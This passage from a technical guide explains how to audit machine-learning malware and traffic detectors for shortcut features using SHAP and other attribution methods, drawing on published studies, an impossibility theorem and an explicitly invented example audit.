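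Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used census data to measure how encoding affects SHAP explanations. They trained XGBoost to predict whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000. In one test, they left the model unchanged but grouped ages into 12 intervals and replaced each age with the median of its interval. For one person, age fell from first to fifth place in the SHAP ranking. When they also retrained the model on grouped ages, age moved by up to 20 places for some people.

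SHAP may still have computed the attributions correctly. Grouping ages removes information, so a retrained model may actually rely less on age. When the model was left unchanged, SHAP explained a slightly different input from the one used for the original prediction. Hwang and colleagues also searched for age intervals that would make age look unimportant. The explanations still implied the original prediction in 88.6% of cases with two intervals and 94.6% with seven.

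A vendor could use the same trick to hide a detector's reliance on time-to-live values or dates if the auditor receives only processed data. The auditor should therefore ask for the raw fields and the code that encodes them, and compute attributions on exactly the inputs that the deployed detector receives.

Mohseni and colleagues saw a similar effect in malware detection when they copied 20 EMBER features. In a LightGBM detector, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26. Together, the originals and copies had 4.32, only 6% more than before, so grouping by source removes most of the apparent change. The effect also depended on the model. As the number of copies grew to 100, the loss in LightGBM settled at 40% to 50%. In XGBoost, some groups of features lost more than 80% of their attribution, while others occasionally gained.

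### One feature that mixes a signal with an artifact

Grouping columns by source doesn't help when a single number combines a genuine signal with an artifact. Entropy is the usual example in malware detection. A program may have high entropy because it hides an encrypted malicious payload or because it is packed, which is also common in legitimate software. Mohseni and colleagues found that byte entropy, byte counts and string features were correlated in two malware datasets. They suggested packing as one common cause but did not measure it.

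Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs, with high entropy distributed as follows:

| Programs | Malicious with high entropy | Benign with high entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | 600 of 600 | 100 of 100 |
| Not packed | 200 of 400 | 0 of 900 |
| All | 800 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |

A detector that flags high entropy is right 85% of the time. Setting entropy to "low" in the test data reduces this to 50%, so the detector depends on entropy. But a packed file and a file with an encrypted payload both have "high" entropy and get the same attribution. Neither the ablation nor the attribution shows how much of the score comes from packing.

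Counting within each row shows that the detector flags every packed program, so it can't separate packed malware from harmless packed software. Among unpacked programs, it finds half of the malware with no false alarms. If a company packed 60% of its harmless software, the detector's false alarm rate would rise from 10% to 60%.

Real detectors use many features, so the auditor also has to change the files. The auditor can pack harmless programs and extract their features again to see whether packing can trigger an alarm, as Aghakhani and colleagues did with nine packing tools. Packing also changes a program's imports, strings and sections, and may remove its digital signature, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

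The auditor can test entropy more directly by appending random bytes to unsigned, harmless programs, which usually still run afterward. Appending the same number of bytes of ordinary text to another copy of each program controls for the larger file size. If only the random bytes raise the score, the detector responds to entropy even in programs with no packing or malicious payload. If packing raises the score but neither addition does, the detector probably relies on another effect of packing, such as the missing imports.

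## What to conclude when no shortcut is found, and what to report

Finding no shortcut, even after following every step so far, is much weaker evidence than finding one. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a single shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't show that the model is trustworthy. They say that proving an arbitrary model free of such flaws is still an unsolved problem.

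Shortcuts are hard to rule out partly because there are so many combinations of features to check. A detector with 80 features has 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three, and a shortcut may use a larger group. Rare artifacts are also easy to miss. If an artifact causes 1% of alarms, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen explanations has a 37% chance of seeing none of them. An auditor who reads 300 and finds no artifact can be 95% confident that artifacts cause less than about 1% of alarms, assuming the auditor would recognise one.

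### Looking for an artifact nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that assumption on images. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check whether a network used this shortcut, they added the same artifact to images the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as using the shortcut only if more than 85% of those images moved to the class with the planted artifact. A network counted as clean only if the share was below 10% for every artifact.

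They then measured how similar the networks' attribution maps looked, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The table gives the results for bone age.

| Comparison | Gradients, tag | Integrated gradients, tag | Gradients, blur | Integrated gradients, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on images with the artifact, against a perfect explanation (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
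| Shortcut network against clean network, images without the artifact (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Shortcut network against clean network, images with the artifact (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The attributions highlighted the tag when it was in the image but largely missed the blur. They also highlighted the tag for clean networks that did not use it, much as the watermark attracted attributions in the cat and dog experiment. An auditor who trusted the attributions would have wrongly concluded that these networks relied on the tag.

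The second row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the artifact and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations give no warning here. Their figures don't establish this, because similarities of 0.24 to 0.37 mean the maps did differ. But two clean networks trained with different seeds might differ just as much, and the published comparison doesn't include that baseline.

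Two other kinds of explanation had the same basic limitation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user supplies, so the user has to think of the hospital tag first. Influence functions find the training images that most affected a decision, which helps only if the user picks a test image with the tag.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before, and only some knew that the model might use an artifact. The table gives median ratings. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image.

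| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. But "ineffective" is a little too strong for the other results, because without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the clean model's at 4. People became more doubtful, but a 3 is unlikely to stop anyone from using a model, and the ratings don't show whether anyone spotted the artifact.

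### A reply, and what carries over to security

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity measures. In a test with artificial attribution maps, perfect maps and pure noise scored almost the same on the comparison for ordinary images (0.991 and 0.996).

They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones on simple pictures of shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to tell from single explanations which kind each of the remaining networks was. With integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on the first dataset and at least 98.7% on the second, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it did about as well on images of unrelated classes without the artifact, where a person could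 see nothing unusual.

So attributions can contain traces of a shortcut that people miss. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples of the same artifact, and an auditor looking for an unknown artifact has no such examples. A harder test would train the classifier on networks that use a stripe and test it on networks that use a square. The classifier may also have detected other side effects of training the networks on altered images.

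Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend beyond images. The problem is probably smaller for detectors with named features. Every IP packet has a time-to-live value, for example, and a flow's value has its own row in the ranking, so the auditor doesn't need to guess which samples to explain. Artifacts without their own row are more like the blur. The missing Ethernet headers in the VPN recordings changed the meaning of dozens of bytes at once, and no single byte was labelled as the recording format.

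An auditor can test how reliable a negative result is by using planted artifacts. A colleague plants artifacts of different strengths in copies of the training data, such as a meaningless string in 2%, 10% or 50% of the malware, and trains a detector on each copy. The auditor then runs the usual audit on these detectors without knowing what was planted. If the audit misses most of the planted artifacts, its failure to find a shortcut in the real detector is poor evidence that none exists. Finding them all makes that evidence stronger, though real artifacts may be harder to recognise than a meaningless string.

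### What some attributions cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some questions, certain attributions are no more reliable than guessing. One such question is whether a small change to a feature would change the score of a given sample. The result covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is *complete*, like integrated gradients, so the attributions sum to the score's difference from the reference.
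- It is *linear*, so if the model just adds up separate functions of the features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. A detector with one feature *x*, such as a scaled packet size, shows the problem. The sample has *x* = 0.8 and the reference input has *x* = 0.

- Detector A outputs min(*x*, 0.5). Its score is 0.5 at the sample and stays there if *x* changes slightly.
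- Detector B outputs max(0, 5(*x* − 0.7)), capped at 1. Its score is also 0.5 at the sample, but falls to 0.25 if *x* drops to 0.75.

Both detectors score 0 at the reference, so by completeness both attributions are 0.5. A third detector's score could rise along the way and fall back to 0 exactly at *x* = 0.8. Its attribution would be zero even though small changes to *x* changed the score.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Take any rule that decides from the attributions alone whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Let its sensitivity be the lowest chance of flagging any model that responds, and its specificity the lowest chance of clearing any model that doesn't. Then

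specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what a weighted coin achieves. A rule guaranteed to flag responsive models 90% of the time can't be guaranteed to clear the others more than 10% of the time.

The theorem requires a continuous feature, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for features with more than a few distinct values. The model class must be able to represent piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can, and some of the reference data must lie outside the range of changes in question. A neural network that uses flow features meets these conditions, but a malware detector with only yes-or-no features does not. Tree ensembles also fall outside the exact theorem because their outputs change in steps, though the same kind of example is easy to build from steps.

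This is a worst-case result, so attributions could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, none from security. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tried to predict from the attributions whether the output would vary by an unusually large amount. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

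Testing a named feature directly avoids the theorem, because the auditor then observes the model's response instead of inferring it from an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tries this takes. Suppose that the score can change by at most *L* per unit of the feature, and that the auditor tries *n* random values within a distance δ. If the feature can move the score by at least ε, the auditor detects this with probability

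1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

and never accuses a feature that has no effect in that range. With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries give a 92% chance. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 tries for a chance above 90%, so direct testing is practical for a short list of suspects but not for a search through all combinations. It also requires the auditor to have a suspect, which was the difficulty in the experiments with unknown artifacts.

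*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. Two equally good models may rely on different features in a correlated pair. A faithful ranking then has to put a different feature first for each model, but a stable one has to use the same order for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unordered. For a report, this means listing strongly correlated features as tied or as one group, especially if the audit concerns a dataset and not a single detector.

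### The person reading the ranking

A person still has to judge even an accurate ranking. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) showed security experts the output of several attribution methods. One expert with over ten years of experience reviewed eight rankings for the same PDF malware detector and would have kept only those from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which put the average position of images at the top. Neither method's top ten includes a JavaScript count. The expert would have rejected LIME's list, which starts with a JavaScript count, although Warnecke and colleagues found that JavaScript was one of the clearest signs of malware in this collection.

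The researchers may have made a similar mistake by listing the position of the end-of-file marker among the "key malicious features". In the counts by Warnecke and colleagues, this position was a top feature for the benign class and was non-zero in 100% of benign and 93.4% of malicious documents. Its exact value might still separate the classes, but the feature's name alone is no reason to accept it.

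An expert can instead dismiss an odd feature without checking whether the model uses it. In a test on system logs, about half the methods gave the most weight to a routine message about receiving a block of data. Another expert said that the message should not have been chosen. The expert may have been right about what indicates a fault, but the model could still have used the message. Replacing it in a few hundred log sequences and rescoring them would have shown whether the model did. The PDF expert responded better to an unfamiliar feature, apparently the number of dots in the author's name, and asked to see files where it had helped.

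Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, also found that explanations need to be read alongside statistics about the input data. In a botnet dataset, SHAP gave destination port 3389 an attribution of 0.54, and they judged the feature spurious because real traffic is unlikely to follow the same pattern. Their suspicion is reasonable, but 3389 is also the standard port for Microsoft's remote desktop service, which attackers do target. The port's frequency in benign traffic elsewhere would be better evidence than either argument.

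Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Some said they would compare the features an explanation highlighted with their own expectations to catch a model that had learned the wrong thing. Others hoped to learn from the model what to look out for. If the model uses a shortcut, these practitioners could learn it too. Some also feared that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

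Bhusal and colleagues and Mink and colleagues each interviewed a small number of people, and neither team planted an artifact to see who would find it. The interviews show how analysts reason about explanations, but not how often the analysts are wrong. Besides setting the objective first, a simple safeguard is to apply the same frequency count and ablation to both plausible and odd features.

Models can be built to mislead explanation methods, so an audit of an untrusted supplier's model needs other evidence, such as tests on data the supplier has never seen.

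### What the report should contain

To judge an audit, readers need to know which shortcuts it could have detected but didn't find. Arp and colleagues recommend writing down the objective, discussing the dataset's limits openly, and keeping the test data apart until the final evaluation. The test data should be kept apart during the audit too, so the data used to choose which features to remove can't also be used to compute the final score.

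Some performance measures hide false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector finds 94% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, and there are 100 harmless files for each malicious one. Only about 48% of its alarms would be correct. The report should therefore give the share of each type of malware found at a fixed false-alarm rate, and how common malware is where the detector will run.

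The following audit is invented, including all its numbers.

| Item | Invented audit of a Windows malware detector |
|---|---|
| Objective | Recognise malicious programs on office computers by what they do, regardless of compiler, packing tool or build date. Written before the attributions. |
| Data and split | 30,000 files from before July 2025 for training and validation, and 10,000 later files for testing, half of them malicious in each set. All benign files come from two download sites. |
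| Model access | Full access to the boosted trees, their 200 features, the raw files and the extraction program |
| Method settings | Interventional TreeSHAP on the raw score, 1,000 benign background files, 1,000 explained validation files per class |
| Runs and overlap | Five different background sets. Average overlap of the top ten features: 0.94 for malware and 0.91 for benign files, against 0.05 by chance. |
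| Features examined | The 17 features in either top ten. Suspects after counting: build date (1 feature), certificate bytes (4) and entropy (2). |
| Ablation design | Masking with values from random benign files, retraining with five seeds, and 19 random feature sets of the same size as controls |
| Planted artifacts | The audit found all five strings planted in 10% of the malware, but only one of five planted in 2%. |
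| Left untested | Entropy, because the auditor had no time to repack harmless programs; the 183 features outside both top tens |

The next table gives the share of malware in the test data that the detector caught. After each change, the auditor reset the alarm threshold to give 1% false alarms on the validation data. The test data had 1,000 ransomware files and 4,000 other malicious files.

| Version | Ransomware | Other malware | All malware | All malware, range for the 19 random sets |
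|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 96.0% | 93.5% | 94.0% | does not apply |
| Build date masked | 94.0% | 65.5% | 71.2% | 92.9–94.1% |
| Certificate bytes masked | 95.5% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Both masked | 93.8% | 64.8% | 70.6% | 90.1–93.9% |
| Retrained without build date (average) | 95.6% | 92.5% | 93.1% | 92.8–94.2% |

The detector clearly relied on the build date, mostly for malware other than ransomware, and the build date is a shortcut under the stated objective. A new detector can do nearly as well on this data without the build date, but it may be using a proxy, so the auditor should compute the new detector's attributions too. Masking the certificate bytes had no more effect than masking random features.

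A fair summary of this audit would say that the build date was a shortcut, the certificate bytes had no clear effect, and entropy remains a suspected shortcut. It would also say that the audit could easily have missed an artifact present in only 2% of the malware, and that nobody has tested the detector on benign software from other sources. Reporting only "one shortcut found and fixed" would be wrong because it omits this remaining uncertainty.
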